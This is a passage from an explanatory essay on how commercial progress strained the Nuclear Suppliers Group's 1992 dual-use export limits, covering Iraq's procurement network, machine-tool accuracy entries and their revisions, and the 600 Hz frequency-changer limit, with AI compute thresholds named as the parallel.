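# How commercial progress overtook the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use limits, and the comparison with AI compute thresholds

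## The 1992 list and how a numerical limit works

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) consists of 48 governments that coordinate their controls on nuclear exports. It has no founding treaty, secretariat or general budget, and it makes decisions by consensus. It maintains two sets of guidelines, each with its own list of goods. Both are published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. The first list dates from 1978 and covers equipment made for nuclear work. The second dates from 1992 and covers industrial goods that also have a nuclear use, such as machine tools, strong steels, vacuum pumps and fast cameras. Governments cannot examine every vacuum pump traded, so the 1992 list uses numerical limits, on measurements such as inlet width and pumping speed, to define which pumps are controlled.

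A number of this kind, called a control limit, determines whether a product needs an export licence. It stays the same until the member governments agree to change it, while manufacturers keep improving the product. Lawmakers have since written similar limits for computer chips and for the amount of computation used to train an AI model, so how the nuclear limits became outdated is now relevant well outside the nuclear field.

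### Iraq and the gap in the trigger list

India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, after importing nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. The following year, seven supplier governments began meeting in London to tighten the terms on which they sold such technology. Their meetings produced the trigger list in 1978, so called because the sale of anything on it triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards, the inspections and bookkeeping that track nuclear material in the buying country. According to the NSG's current description of itself, the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), items on the list must be "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing special fissionable material, which in practice means plutonium and enriched uranium.

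A gas centrifuge for enriching uranium passes that test, but the lathe used to machine it does not, and in 1978 the NSG had no list that covered lathes. The group did not meet from 1978 to 1991, though its guidelines stayed in place.

Iraq was a party throughout to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards. IAEA inspectors visited its research centre at Tuwaitha twice a year. According to Thorne (1992), *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, the declared facilities made up not much more than a quarter of the site. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare everything it had that was usable for nuclear weapons, and told the IAEA to carry out inspections there. Iraq at first denied having any such material.

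In May the first team found wrecked buildings stripped of their equipment. At a second site, Tarmiya, it found an electricity supply much too large for the transformer factory that Iraq claimed to have there. The next team chased a convoy of nearly a hundred heavy vehicles leaving an army camp by the back gate, and photographed its load of magnets for calutrons, which separate uranium isotopes electromagnetically. On 7 July Iraq declared that it had worked on three methods of enrichment (calutrons, centrifuges and a chemical process), and it turned out to hold nearly 400 tonnes of uranium it had never reported. In September the sixth team seized papers on the design of an implosion weapon, and Iraqi officials responded by holding the inspectors in a Baghdad car park for three days and nights.

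In November, the eighth team investigated Iraq's suppliers. Its report, which reached the Security Council in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1991), described a large and highly successful purchasing network. The Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission bought through other state bodies, placed some orders directly with manufacturers and others through foreign middlemen, and had Iraqi workshops finish some of the parts. The Iraqi State Electric Establishment ordered six large iron pieces directly from a western European foundry. At about the same time, a European company acting as a middleman ordered 28 more from the same foundry, six of them to the same specification. The inspectors concluded that the pieces were cores and return irons for the calutron magnets at Tarmiya. An Iraqi works did the final machining, and before that step nothing about the iron revealed its purpose.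 The team believed that some other suppliers must have known, or could reasonably have inferred, what they were helping to build.

Much of the remaining equipment was the kind ordinary factories buy, though some came with fixtures made for the job. The table lists it next to the entries from the dual-use list that followed in 1992.

| Equipment the inspectors traced | Entry in the 1992 list |
|---|---|
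| Flow-forming machine, with mandrels and rollers | 1.1 Spin-forming and flow-forming machines |
| Three large computer-controlled machine tools | 1.2 Numerically controlled machine tools |
| Vacuum-induction furnaces | 1.4 Vacuum induction furnaces |
| Cold isostatic press, usable for shaping explosive charges | 1.5 Isostatic presses |
| Horizontal and vertical balancing machines | 3.3 Centrifugal balancing machines |
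| High-frequency converters for running centrifuges | 3.5 Frequency changers |
| Bellows valves | 3.9 Valves with a bellows seal |

The match is by kind only, since a particular machine would also have had to meet the limits in its entry. Even so, it is close enough to show what the drafters had in mind. The match is also incomplete, because the iron castings, probably the least suspicious purchase, have no entry in the 1992 list.

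The trigger list covered finished centrifuges but not the dual-use equipment for making them. In the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Australia* (1997), the NSG concluded that a large part of Iraq's effort had gone into buying dual-use goods that the guidelines did not cover and using them to build trigger-list items.

The controls did have some effect. In a later IAEA report on Iraq, Iraqi scientists and officials said that export controls and voluntary refusals by several suppliers had severely hampered their work on laser enrichment, most notably by preventing them from obtaining copper vapour lasers. They had an interest in making the programme look small, so their statements call for some caution. But a control has a fair chance of stopping sales of a specialised laser, which presumably has few makers and few buyers, unlike a milling machine.

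### The guidelines of July 1992

The NSG had started work on dual-use goods before these inspections. In 1990 a conference reviewing the NPT had asked suppliers to coordinate their controls on goods that the treaty's wording left out, such as tritium. The group met in The Hague on 5 to 7 March 1991, for the first time in twelve years. It set up a working group there to develop a list of dual-use goods, according to a summary of a British Foreign Office file, *Pages 10-12 from FCO 177-95* (2023). What the inspectors found in Iraq from May onwards made that work urgent.

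Twenty-seven governments agreed on the result and notified the IAEA on 15 May 1992. The agency published the text in July as *Communications Received from Certain Member States* (1992), better known as INFCIRC/254/Rev.1/Part 2. The British government told Parliament that month, in a written answer in Hansard (1992), that the participants meant to apply the new controls by the end of the year. The controls started on 1 January 1993, according to VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*, an overview by a London treaty-verification institute.

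Under the guidelines' Basic Principle, suppliers should not authorise a transfer of listed goods to a state without nuclear weapons for use in a nuclear explosive or in nuclear facilities outside safeguards. They should also refuse "when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion" to such a use. Otherwise, they may license the transfer. Officials should consider whether the buying state is in the NPT and under full safeguards, whether the goods suit the stated purpose and the purpose suits the buyer, and whether the buyer has a record of clandestine purchasing or earlier refusals. Before approving a transfer, they should obtain a statement of what the buyer will use the goods for and where, and an assurance that the goods will not be used for a nuclear explosive.

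This makes the list much milder than a ban. Evans (2014), in *Revising export control lists*, suggests thinking of licensing as a "trade enabler", because without it the cautious choice would be not to trade in the goods at all. The NSG itself claims that its members have refused few NPT parties, and that almost all refusals concerned states with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes. No independent count supports that claim. If it is roughly right, a company whose product crosses a control limit usually faces paperwork, delay and some uncertainty, but rarely loses the sale, which matters when judging how much harm a badly placed limit does.

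The guidelines are not legally binding. Each government applies them through its national law and decides each licence application itself. In 1992, NSG members agreed to tell one another about refusals and not to approve a transfer that another member had refused without first consulting that member, which stops a buyer from simply moving on to the next supplier. Many states can also require a licence for unlisted goods if the buyer may intend them for a nuclear weapons programme, a "catch-all" power that the NSG added to its guidelines in 2004.

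VERTIC counts about 65 items on the list attached to the guidelines, in eight groups. The first four groups cover industrial equipment, materials, equipment for separating uranium isotopes, and equipment for making heavy water. The fifth covers the development of implosion systems, the sixth covers explosives and their detonators, and the seventh covers instruments for nuclear tests. The last group, "other", covers neutron generators, tritium, helium-3 and some equipment for handling radioactive material.

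The trigger list gives examples, so a licensing officer has to judge what the maker designed an item for. The dual-use list is definitive, so the officer compares the product's data sheet with the entry and mostly doesn't need to consider the designer's intentions. According to the IAEA circular of 2026, its entries are technically detailed and narrow so that they cover only goods that are "significant" and "controllable". Mass spectrometers, instruments that sort atoms by weight, can fall under either list. The 1992 dual-use entry covers several types that can resolve ions as heavy as uranium, but it excludes those specially designed to sample the uranium gas stream of an enrichment plant, because the trigger list covers them.

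### The forms a limit takes

The simplest numerical limit is a minimum level of performance. Enrichment plants run on a compound of uranium and fluorine, and an electrolytic cell for producing fluorine needs an export licence if it makes more than 250 grams an hour. When a smaller number means better performance, as with a machine tool's error, the limit is written as a maximum but works the same way.

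Other entries set a range. Crucibles made of magnesium oxide at least 98% pure, which withstands molten uranium and plutonium, are on the list if they hold between 150 millilitres and 8 litres, so a nine-litre crucible needs no licence. The range of 75 to 400 millimetres appears in four separate entries, for rotor-forming mandrels, composite tubes, bellows tooling and filament-winding machines, presumably because it spans the diameters of centrifuge rotors that the drafters expected. The winding-machine entry still covers larger machines, because it applies to machines "capable of" winding rotors of those diameters, even if they can also wind wider tubes.

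A third form requires several conditions to hold together. A superconducting solenoid magnet needs a licence only if it meets all four of these:

- a field of more than 2 teslas
- a length more than twice its inner diameter
- an inner diameter of more than 300 millimetres
- a field uniform to better than 1% over the central half of its inner volume

A magnet that fails one of these conditions is not controlled, however strong it is. The entry for portable pulse generators, which can fire detonators, has seven conditions, including that the unit weigh less than 25 kilograms and have no side longer than 25.4 centimetres. A 26-kilogram unit with the same electrical performance falls outside that part of the entry.

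Some limits count a feature instead of measuring performance. The list includes wire-type electrical discharge machines, which cut metal with sparks from a moving wire, if they can coordinate five or more axes of motion at once. It excludes four-axis machines of this type regardless of how precisely they cut.

The drafters could also combine quantities in a formula. For most flash X-ray machines, which photograph the inside of an imploding test assembly, the IAEA circular of 1992 sets the limit on a figure of merit:

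K = 1.7 × 10³ × V^2.65 × Q

V is the peak electron energy in millions of electron volts, and Q is the charge in coulombs accelerated in a pulse (or, for pulses longer than a microsecond, the most accelerated in any one microsecond). A machine with a peak energy between 0.5 and 25 million electron volts needs a licence if K is 0.25 or more. At 1 million electron volts, K reaches 0.25 with a charge of about 147 microcoulombs. At 2 million, about 23 microcoulombs is enough, because doubling the energy multiplies K by 2^2.65, or roughly 6.3. A formula like this covers designs that reach the same result with different combinations of energy and charge, which a minimum on either quantity alone would not.

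Many entries then exempt ordinary goods by name. The magnet entry leaves out magnets for medical imaging systems, and the furnace entry leaves out furnaces for semiconductor wafers. The entry for carbon dioxide lasers applies to pulsed lasers above 500 watts with pulses shorter than 200 nanoseconds. According to a note, the drafters did not want to control the industrial lasers of 1 to 5 kilowatts that cut and weld metal, which are more powerful but run continuously or in longer pulses. The drafters thus knew that a power limit alone would cover many ordinary metalworking lasers, but they could check their limits only against the market of 1992.

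Some limits hardly depend on the market. The list covers lithium metal, hydrides and alloys if the share of the isotope lithium-6 is above the 7.5% found in nature. Better commercial products will not change that figure. The limits that commercial progress can overtake are those the drafters set by considering what ordinary products could do at the time.

### Over-capture and under-capture

A made-up example shows what can go wrong with a numerical limit. Suppose one step in making a bomb requires a laboratory stirrer that turns at 1,000 revolutions a minute, so governments require a licence to export any stirrer that can reach at least that speed. In the first year manufacturers export 1,000 stirrers, of which 50 are that fast. Two of the 50 buyers want the stirrer for a bomb. An official who reads every application will find one such buyer in every 25.

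Ten years later, motors are cheap, and 600 of the 1,000 stirrers reach the limit. Bakeries buy them. If there are still two bad buyers, only one in 300 applications is suspect, and several hundred bakers have to wait for approval. This is called over-capture, which means that the limit catches many ordinary products or buyers of little concern.

The limit still covered all the faster stirrers because it was a fixed minimum. A stirrer that reaches 5,000 revolutions a minute also meets a minimum of 1,000. Products cannot fall outside such a limit by improving, although people speak of outdated limits as if they could. As products improve, the minimum covers a growing share of the market.

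Under-capture is the opposite error, where a limit misses products that are good enough for the feared use. It can happen even if the limit stays the same. A chemist may find that the process works at 800 revolutions, or that two 700-revolution stirrers in a row work as well as one fast one, and stirrers that slow don't need a licence.

The wording of a limit can also create gaps. If the governments had listed stirrers "with a top speed between 1,000 and 2,000", a new model with a top speed of 2,500 would not be controlled, and the buyer could run it at a lower speed. If they had added "and with a steel bowl", a stirrer with a ceramic bowl would not be controlled either. Ranges and added conditions spare harmless goods, which is why drafters like them, but they can also exempt a product that is better or built differently.

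The usual remedy for over-capture is decontrol, which means taking an item off the list or relaxing its limit. Governments could raise the stirrer limit to 3,000, which would free most of the bakers from the paperwork. But the bomb-maker still needs only 1,000, so any stirrer between the old limit and the new one would meet his needs, and he could now buy it without a licence.

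## Machine tools and the limits on positioning accuracy

Almost every engineering factory buys machine tools, so a badly set limit on them would disrupt far more ordinary trade than one on flash X-ray machines. The NSG set its accuracy limits for machine tools at 4 and 6 micrometres in 1992, and both figures were still on the list in 2023. (A micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre, and a human hair is roughly 70 micrometres thick.) Meanwhile, the member governments rewrote most of the text around them, and those changes affected which machines needed a licence at least as much as the figures did.

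### Axes, contours and accuracy

A machine tool shapes a part by cutting material away. A lathe spins the part against a cutter, a process called turning. A milling machine spins the cutter instead, and a grinding machine uses an abrasive wheel, often for the last and finest cuts. A numerically controlled machine follows a program of numbers, so no operator has to steer it by hand.

Each independent movement of a machine tool is an axis. A linear axis moves the part or the tool in a straight line, and a rotary axis turns or tilts it. Cutting a curve requires contouring control, in which the controller moves two or more axes together and continually adjusts their relative speeds. Similarly, on an Etch A Sketch toy, one knob draws a straight line, but drawing a circle requires turning both knobs at constantly changing rates. A lathe can turn a hemisphere with two coordinated axes. A milling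 machine with five, usually three linear and two rotary, can keep its cutter at the right angle all the way around a turbine blade without anyone having to unclamp and reposition the blade.

Positioning accuracy is how closely an axis reaches its programmed position. The NSG uses the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) test ISO 230/2, with some conditions of its own. For 12 hours before the test, the tester keeps the machine and the measuring equipment at the same temperature and runs the slides as they will run in the test. The tester then moves one axis in steps from one end of its travel to the other, at its fastest speed, with the other axes held at the middle of their travel, and records how far it stops from each target. The measuring equipment must be at least four times as accurate as the machine, so testing an axis accurate to 6 micrometres requires an instrument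 accurate to 1.5 micrometres or better.

The test produces one figure for each axis, measured while that axis moves alone and the machine cuts nothing. A smaller figure means more accurate positioning. The quality of a finished part also depends on the spindle, the stiffness of the frame, the wear of the cutter and the skill of the machinist, so the figure is only an indirect measure of what a factory can make.

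### The entry of 1992

Under the IAEA circular of 1992, the entry covered machines for turning, milling or grinding that could contour in at least two axes. Such a machine needed a licence if it had any of these features:

- two or more rotary axes that take part in contouring, whatever their accuracy
- a spindle that tilts during cutting (milling and grinding machines only)
- a spindle that strays sideways by less than 0.6 micrometres in a revolution or, on a lathe, lengthwise by less than that
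- a positioning accuracy better than 0.001 degrees on any rotary axis
- a positioning accuracy better than 4 micrometres on any linear axis for a grinding machine, or 6 micrometres for a milling or turning machine

The rotary limit is about as demanding as the linear ones, because an error of 0.001 degrees moves a point 200 millimetres from the centre of rotation by about 3.5 micrometres.

A note then exempted from the 6-micrometre limit any milling or turning machine with an accuracy of 5 micrometres or worse "along one linear axis". Read literally, this made 5 micrometres on the worst axis the working limit in 1992. The figure of 6 had no effect, because any machine that was not exempt had all its axes better than 5 micrometres. A lathe with two axes at 5.5 micrometres therefore needed no licence on grounds of linear accuracy, even though it was better than the commonly quoted limit of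 6.

Besides lathes, mills and grinders, the entry covered machines that cut with water jets, lasers or electron beams if they had two coordinated rotary axes accurate to better than 0.003 degrees. It also covered precise spindles, slides and position sensors sold separately, and diamond cutting tips with no flaw visible at 400 times magnification. Circuit boards and rotary tables needed a licence if they could bring an uncontrolled machine up to the controlled level.

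### The amendment of 1995

The governments replaced most of this text in November 1995, about three years after the controls started. The IAEA published the new version, INFCIRC/254/Rev.2/Part 2/Mod.1, as *Communications of 30 November 1995 Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (1996). In their covering notes, the governments gave "developments in nuclear-related technology" and a need for clarity as the reasons.

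Most of the changes relaxed the entry. The governments removed the spindle tests, so a lathe with an excellent spindle and a 7-micrometre axis no longer needed a licence. They stopped counting rotary axes on lathes. They also exempted lathes that could not machine diameters above 35 millimetres and some automatic lathes that make small parts from bar stock. Finally, they removed the water-jet, laser and electron-beam machines, the wire-type electrical discharge machines, and the separate components.

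In 1992, grinding machines for making tools and cutters were exempt only if they were no better than the limits for accuracy and spindle error. From 1995 they were exempt regardless of performance, and the governments also exempted grinders for crankshafts and camshafts. Car factories and toolmakers buy these machines, so the purpose was presumably to ease ordinary trade.

Milling machines with more than 2 metres of travel along the x-axis also became exempt from licensing if that axis's positioning accuracy was worse than 30 micrometres, even if they had two contouring rotary axes. Under the 1992 text, they would have needed a licence because of the rotary axes alone.

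By contrast, removing the 5-micrometre note tightened the controls, because the 6-micrometre limit finally took effect. A milling machine with axis accuracies of 4.5, 4.5 and 5.2 micrometres was exempt from the accuracy limit in 1992 but needed a licence from 1995. The limit therefore became stricter for milling machines and all but the smallest lathes, although it is often described as unchanged at 6 micrometres since 1992.

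The amendment also replaced the 1992 entry for numerical control units and the circuit boards designed for them with one for software that enables any combination of electronic devices to coordinate five or more axes for contouring. This wording applies whether the software runs on a purpose-built controller or an ordinary computer, so better or cheaper electronics can't take a product outside it. Manufacturers' software for running a machine not covered by the list stayed exempt.

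### Five axes in 2005

The next substantial revision came in 2005 and appeared as Rev.7 in the IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (2006). Milling and grinding machines now needed a licence if they could coordinate five or more axes for contouring, again regardless of their accuracy.

In the covering notes, governments said this clause was partly meant "to control new technology". But the US Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that writes most American export rules, adopted the text nine years later, and its *Implementation of Understandings Reached* (2014) called the clause a clarification that did not expand the controls.

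The American description fits most five-axis machines. They have three linear axes and two rotary ones, and the rule on two rotary axes had covered them since 1992. The exception is a machine such as a hexapod, which holds its tool on six struts and tilts it by changing their lengths. It can make the same movements as an ordinary five-axis mill without any rotary axes. Before 2005 the NSG text covered a hexapod mill only if its linear accuracy was better than 6 micrometres. A technical note in Rev.7 names hexapods as machines that the new clause includes, so for them the clause looks like a real extension. The clause also closed a gap like the one that the steel-bowl condition left for stirrers.

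Rev.7 made two further changes that mattered for particular machines:

- A machine that combines turning, milling or grinding must pass the test for each. A lathe with a tilting milling head may be free as a lathe, but it needs a licence as a milling machine if two of its rotary axes take part in contouring. The 1992 text had covered "any combination" of the three, and the 1995 text had left those words out.
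- Machines that can make only gears, crankshafts or camshafts, tools or cutters, or extruder worms became exempt altogether. Until then the nearest exemptions had covered only grinding machines.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) kept all of these limits. Rev.11, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019), falls between two editions with identical figures, so it very probably had the same ones. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026), the IAEA published the newest edition, Rev.13, on 21 April 2026. It collects decisions from 2023 to 2025 and is not in the table, which stops at 2023.

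| Feature | 1992 | 1995 amendment | 2005 revision, unchanged in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning: linear accuracy | Better than 6 µm, exempt if one axis is 5 µm or worse | Better than 6 µm, for diameters above 35 mm | Same as 1995 |
| Milling: linear accuracy | Better than 6 µm, exempt if one axis is 5 µm or worse | Better than 6 µm | Same as 1995 |
| Grinding: linear accuracy | Better than 4 µm | Better than 4 µm | Better than 4 µm |
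| Two or more contouring rotary axes | Turning, milling and grinding | Milling and grinding | Milling and grinding |
| Five or more coordinated axes | No separate clause | No separate clause | Milling and grinding |
| Milling with x-axis travel above 2 m | No exemption | Exempt if the x-axis is worse than 30 µm | Same as 1995 |
| Spindle error | Better than 0.6 µm | No limit | No limit |

### The same limit under a newer test

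The NSG still measures accuracy under the 1988 edition of ISO 230/2. The United States moved its version of the NSG's machine-tool entry to the 2006 edition in July 2012. The rule making that change carried out decisions of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a separate group of governments that coordinates export controls on arms and on dual-use goods with military uses. American law lists the two groups' machine-tool entries next to each other, and using one test for both was simpler.

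The same axis gets a smaller number under the newer test, so the Bureau of Industry and Security had to adjust the limits. It reduced each by a quarter, from 6 micrometres to 4.5, from 4 to 3, and from 30 to 22.5. Its stated aim was to leave no difference in scope between its rules and the NSG's. A lower limit normally catches fewer machines, so someone who compared the two lists without noticing that they used different standards would conclude that the United States had relaxed its controls.

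A single factor can achieve this only roughly. The two editions differ mainly in how they treat random scatter. When an axis goes to the same target again and again, it stops in a slightly different place each time. The tester works out the average error at each target and the standard deviation, s, of the individual stops around it. The 1988 edition allows three standard deviations on either side of the average, and the 2006 edition allows two. If the scatter is the same all along the axis, and M is the distance between the highest and lowest average errors, then:

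A (1988) = M + 6s

A (2006) = M + 4s

The ratio between the two is exactly 0.75 only if M is twice s. Three hypothetical axes illustrate how the ratio varies otherwise, with all figures in micrometres.

| M | s | A (1988) | A (2006) | Limit of 6 (1988) | Limit of 4.5 (2006) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 6.0 | 4.5 | Exactly at the limit | Exactly at the limit |
| 3.6 | 0.3 | 5.4 | 4.8 | Licence needed | No licence needed |
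| 0.3 | 1.0 | 6.3 | 4.3 | No licence needed | Licence needed |

The second axis has consistent errors and little scatter, and the NSG's limit covers it but the American one does not. The third has a lot of scatter, and only the American limit covers it. The difference affects only machines fairly close to the limit, and 0.75 may well be a sensible average for them. Still, a machine can need a licence under one text and not under the other, although governments and manufacturers regard the two limits as the same.

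The NSG does update its standards elsewhere on the list. In December 2009 it moved the entry on coordinate measuring machines, which check the dimensions of finished parts, to a 2009 ISO standard and kept the permitted error the same. By 2023 it had also added a separate limit for machines with three or more axes, which applies to error anywhere in the measuring space. This limit is 1.7 + L/800 micrometres, where L is the measured length in millimetres, or 2.2 micrometres for a length of 400 millimetres.

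ISO has replaced both editions with *Test code for machine tools* (2014), published in the same year as the American rule. A manufacturer that follows the current standard must therefore redo its calculation for the American entry and again for the NSG's.

### From accuracy to repeatability

The Wassenaar Arrangement later replaced positioning accuracy with unidirectional positioning repeatability in its own machine-tool limits. Unidirectional repeatability measures only the scatter when an axis approaches the same target repeatedly from the same side. Suppose an axis is programmed to move to 100 millimetres and stops at 100.0049, 100.0050 and 100.0051. It has excellent repeatability because the stops lie within 0.2 micrometres of each other, even though its accuracy is poor because it overshoots by about 5 micrometres every time.

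A buyer with a good measuring instrument can correct the first kind of error by recording the overshoot along the axis and entering corrections in the controller, which then commands a little less than 100 millimetres. Random scatter cannot be corrected this way, because nobody knows in advance which way the next stop will miss. Repeatability is therefore a better indicator of what a machine could do in the hands of a capable buyer.

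This matters for controls because a manufacturer can ship a good machine with its corrections switched off. The NSG's wording on this is not quite consistent. Its limits apply "with all compensations available", while its test conditions require only the compensation that the manufacturer will export with the machine. A limit on repeatability avoids most of this problem, because the corrections hardly affect repeatability.

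An axis may also stop in a different place depending on whether it arrives from the left or the right, because screws and gears have some play in them. The ISO (2014) standard treats this reversal error separately and lists repeatability for each direction and for both together.

No factor like 0.75 can turn an accuracy limit into a repeatability limit. Of the second and third axes in the table, the one with the better accuracy under the 2006 test has more than three times as much scatter. When Wassenaar switched from accuracy to repeatability, it therefore had to choose a new limit, which was bound to change whether some machines were controlled. The NSG has avoided that disruption by keeping accuracy as its measure, but its limit can miss machines that position consistently and have not had their errors corrected.

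### How far progress has eroded the limits

The accuracy limits are expected to fail by covering too many ordinary machines. How serious this has become depends on how many ordinary machines were more accurate than 6 micrometres in 1992 and how many are now. The successive texts of the list don't record those numbers, so they can't show that 6 micrometres went from exceptional to commonplace. They do show how governments reacted when controls reached ordinary factories.

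They usually exempted a type of machine and left the accuracy limit unchanged. They removed small lathes, crankshaft grinders and gear-cutting machines from the list this way. This is a sensible response to the stirrer problem, because a machine that can cut only gears is little use for making a weapon part, however accurate it is. Relaxing the limit for all machines from 6 micrometres to 4 would have freed the gear cutters, but also every general-purpose mill with an accuracy between those two figures.

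Manufacturers of general-purpose machines do not benefit from these exemptions, and they have a reasonable complaint. As their products improve, a model that never needed a licence can come to need one, even though its customers are the same. Under the list, governments may accept a stated accuracy for a whole model, which the manufacturer calculates by testing five machines and averaging the results for each axis. If an uncontrolled milling or turning model has a stated accuracy of 8 micrometres or better, or a grinding model 6 micrometres or better, the manufacturer should confirm the figure every eighteen months. Governments thus expected models to approach the limit and chose to monitor them instead of changing the limit.

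Averaging also leaves a small gap in the controls, because some machines can be more accurate than the limit even when the average for their model is not. Suppose the best axis of a milling model measures 5.6, 5.8, 6.1, 6.4 and 6.6 micrometres on the five machines. The average is 6.1, so the model needs no licence on grounds of accuracy, although two of the five machines are more accurate than the 6-micrometre limit.

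The exemption for long milling machines is more easily overtaken by progress than the headline limits. A five-axis mill with 3 metres of travel, the kind that cuts large aircraft parts, is exempt if its positioning accuracy is 35 micrometres. If the manufacturer improves that to 28, the mill needs a licence because the rule on rotary axes applies again, even though it is still far less accurate than the NSG's 6-micrometre limit for three-axis mills.

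The limit for shorter five-axis mills depends on the number of axes, not accuracy, so a cheap and rather imprecise machine needs a licence just as a superb one does. The spread of five-axis machines to ordinary workshops is eroding this limit, and tracking accuracy would not reveal that. The case for relaxing a limit is probably strongest here, since governments could add an accuracy condition, as they did for long mills. The case against is that two rotary axes let a buyer make complicated shapes in a single set-up, and that a skilled machinist can often achieve better accuracy than the machine's rating.

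Under-capture is harder to see but has also grown in places. The 1995 amendment removed controls on the sensors and circuit boards that could raise an ordinary machine to the controlled level. A buyer can now get an uncontrolled three-axis mill from one supplier and precise position sensors from another, and neither sale falls under the machine-tool entry. A government could still stop these sales under its catch-all power, but only if it had reason to suspect the buyer.

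Manufacturers also cite foreign availability, arguing that a licence requirement loses the sale and prevents nothing if the buyer can get the same machine elsewhere. Governments answer, in the notes that accompany the lists, that they want to keep assurances about peaceful use out of commercial competition. That works only if the main suppliers join. South Korea was among the governments that notified the 1995 amendment, and China became an NSG member in 2004, so two large machine-tool industries came under the same guidelines. Taiwan, another large producer, is not a member.

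China is a member of the NSG, but the guidelines apply to exports, so a Chinese factory that buys a five-axis mill from a Chinese manufacturer needs no export licence. The 2014 US rule confirmed that American companies still need a licence on nuclear grounds to send goods on the nuclear list to China, but not to any other NSG member. This reduces the burden of over-capture in trade among the other members and concentrates it on sales to China and to countries outside the group.

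## Frequency changers and the 600 Hz limit

The NSG has kept the same accuracy figures for machine tools since 1992, but it has rewritten its entry for frequency changers, which are cheaper and far more common. Member governments changed every condition in that entry at a meeting in Seattle in June 2012. By 2015 several manufacturers were shipping products with a top frequency of 599 Hz, just under the 600 Hz limit.

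### What a frequency changer does

A motor that runs on alternating current takes its speed from the frequency of that current, measured in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. The current flows through fixed coils and creates a magnetic field that rotates around the shaft. In a synchronous motor, the shaft turns exactly in step with the field:

revolutions per minute = 120 × frequency ÷ number of magnetic poles

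The mains supplies 50 or 60 Hz, so a two-pole synchronous motor turns at 3,000 or 3,600 revolutions a minute. At 600 Hz it turns at 36,000.

A frequency changer sits between the mains and the motor and supplies the motor with current at the frequency the user sets. It converts the mains supply to direct current, then uses transistors to switch that current on and off thousands of times a second, in a pattern that produces an alternating current of the chosen frequency. Manufacturers usually call these devices drives or inverters. Most are sold to run motors more slowly than the mains would, for example to slow a pump when demand for water falls.

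A gas centrifuge needs one for the opposite reason, to run its motor far faster than the mains could drive it directly. The centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning a tube of uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope moves towards the wall. The IAEA circular of 1992 describes centrifuge motors as synchronous motors that run in a vacuum on 600 to 2,000 Hz. The supply must also be steady, because any drift in its frequency changes the speed of the rotor. Inspectors traced high-frequency converters, among other equipment, in Iraq.

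### The conditions before and after 2012

Under the original entry, a drive needed a licence only if it met all four conditions. The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Czech Republic* (2013) shows the old and new texts side by side.

| Condition | 1992 text | Text adopted in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Not specified | Usable as a motor drive, at fixed or variable frequency |
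| Power | Multiphase, capable of 40 watts or more | Multiphase, 40 volt-amperes or more |
| Frequency | Capable of operating between 600 and 2,000 Hz | Operating at 600 Hz or more |
| Total harmonic distortion | Below 10% | No condition |
| Frequency control | Better than 0.1% | Better than 0.2% |

The Nuclear Suppliers Group still had the 2012 conditions in its edition of July 2023.

Frequency control is how closely a drive holds the frequency the user sets. At 1,000 Hz, the old text covered drives that stay within 1 Hz of that setting. The new text also covers less precise drives that stay within 2 Hz, so the larger number makes the export control stricter.

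Total harmonic distortion measures how far the output departs from a smooth wave. A repeating wave is the sum of a smooth wave at the main frequency and weaker waves, called harmonics, at multiples of it. If V₁ is the voltage at the main frequency and V₂, V₃ and so on are the voltages of the harmonics, then:

distortion = √(V₂² + V₃² + …) ÷ V₁

A drive that produces 100 volts at its main frequency, with harmonics of 8 and 6 volts, has a distortion of exactly 10%, so it needed no licence under the 1992 text, however fast it was.

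The unit of power also changed, from watts to volt-amperes. Volt-amperes are volts multiplied by amperes, but the voltage and current in a motor are slightly out of step, so the useful power in watts is smaller. A small drive that supplies 45 volt-amperes may deliver only 36 watts to its motor, so the change probably brought a few small drives under the controls.

Some invented drives show the combined effect. All of them have a three-phase output of several kilowatts and can run a motor.

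| Frequency range | Distortion | Frequency control | 1992 text | 2012 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000 Hz | 25% | 0.05% | No licence | Licence needed |
| 0 to 1,000 Hz | 5% | 0.15% | No licence | Licence needed |
| 2,200 to 3,000 Hz | 5% | 0.05% | No licence | Licence needed |
| 0 to 1,000 Hz | 25% | 0.5% | No licence | No licence |
| 0 to 500 Hz | 5% | 0.05% | No licence | No licence |

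Removing the 2,000 Hz ceiling probably made little difference. A drive that runs from 0 to 3,000 Hz can operate between 600 and 2,000 Hz, so on a natural reading the old control already covered it, and the ceiling exempted only drives that cannot run below 2,000 Hz.

The distortion condition mattered much more, but it was a poor test. The 1992 entry does not specify whether to measure distortion in the voltage or the current, and the two can differ a lot because a motor's coils smooth the current. Distortion wastes energy and heats the motor, but the motor still turns in step with the main frequency. The condition therefore exempted drives that were fast and steady enough.

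Digital electronics had meanwhile made the frequency-control condition less selective. A modern drive times its switching with a quartz clock, which is accurate to far better than 0.1%, so most digital drives can probably meet either figure. Faster transistors also made 600 Hz easier to reach. As more ordinary drives met the other conditions, more of them would have been exempt only because of their distortion.

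Two changes in wording, however, narrow the control. The phrase about motor drives excludes power supplies that cannot run a motor. The governments also removed "capable of" from the conditions on power and frequency, and added a note that each government decides whether a drive meets the conditions "taking into account hardware and software constraints". The removal and the note together suggest that a drive does not count as operating at 600 Hz or more if its hardware can reach 1,000 Hz but its software limits it to 599 Hz. The machine-tool entry is nearly the opposite, because its accuracy limits apply with all compensations available.

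### Names, built-in drives and software keys

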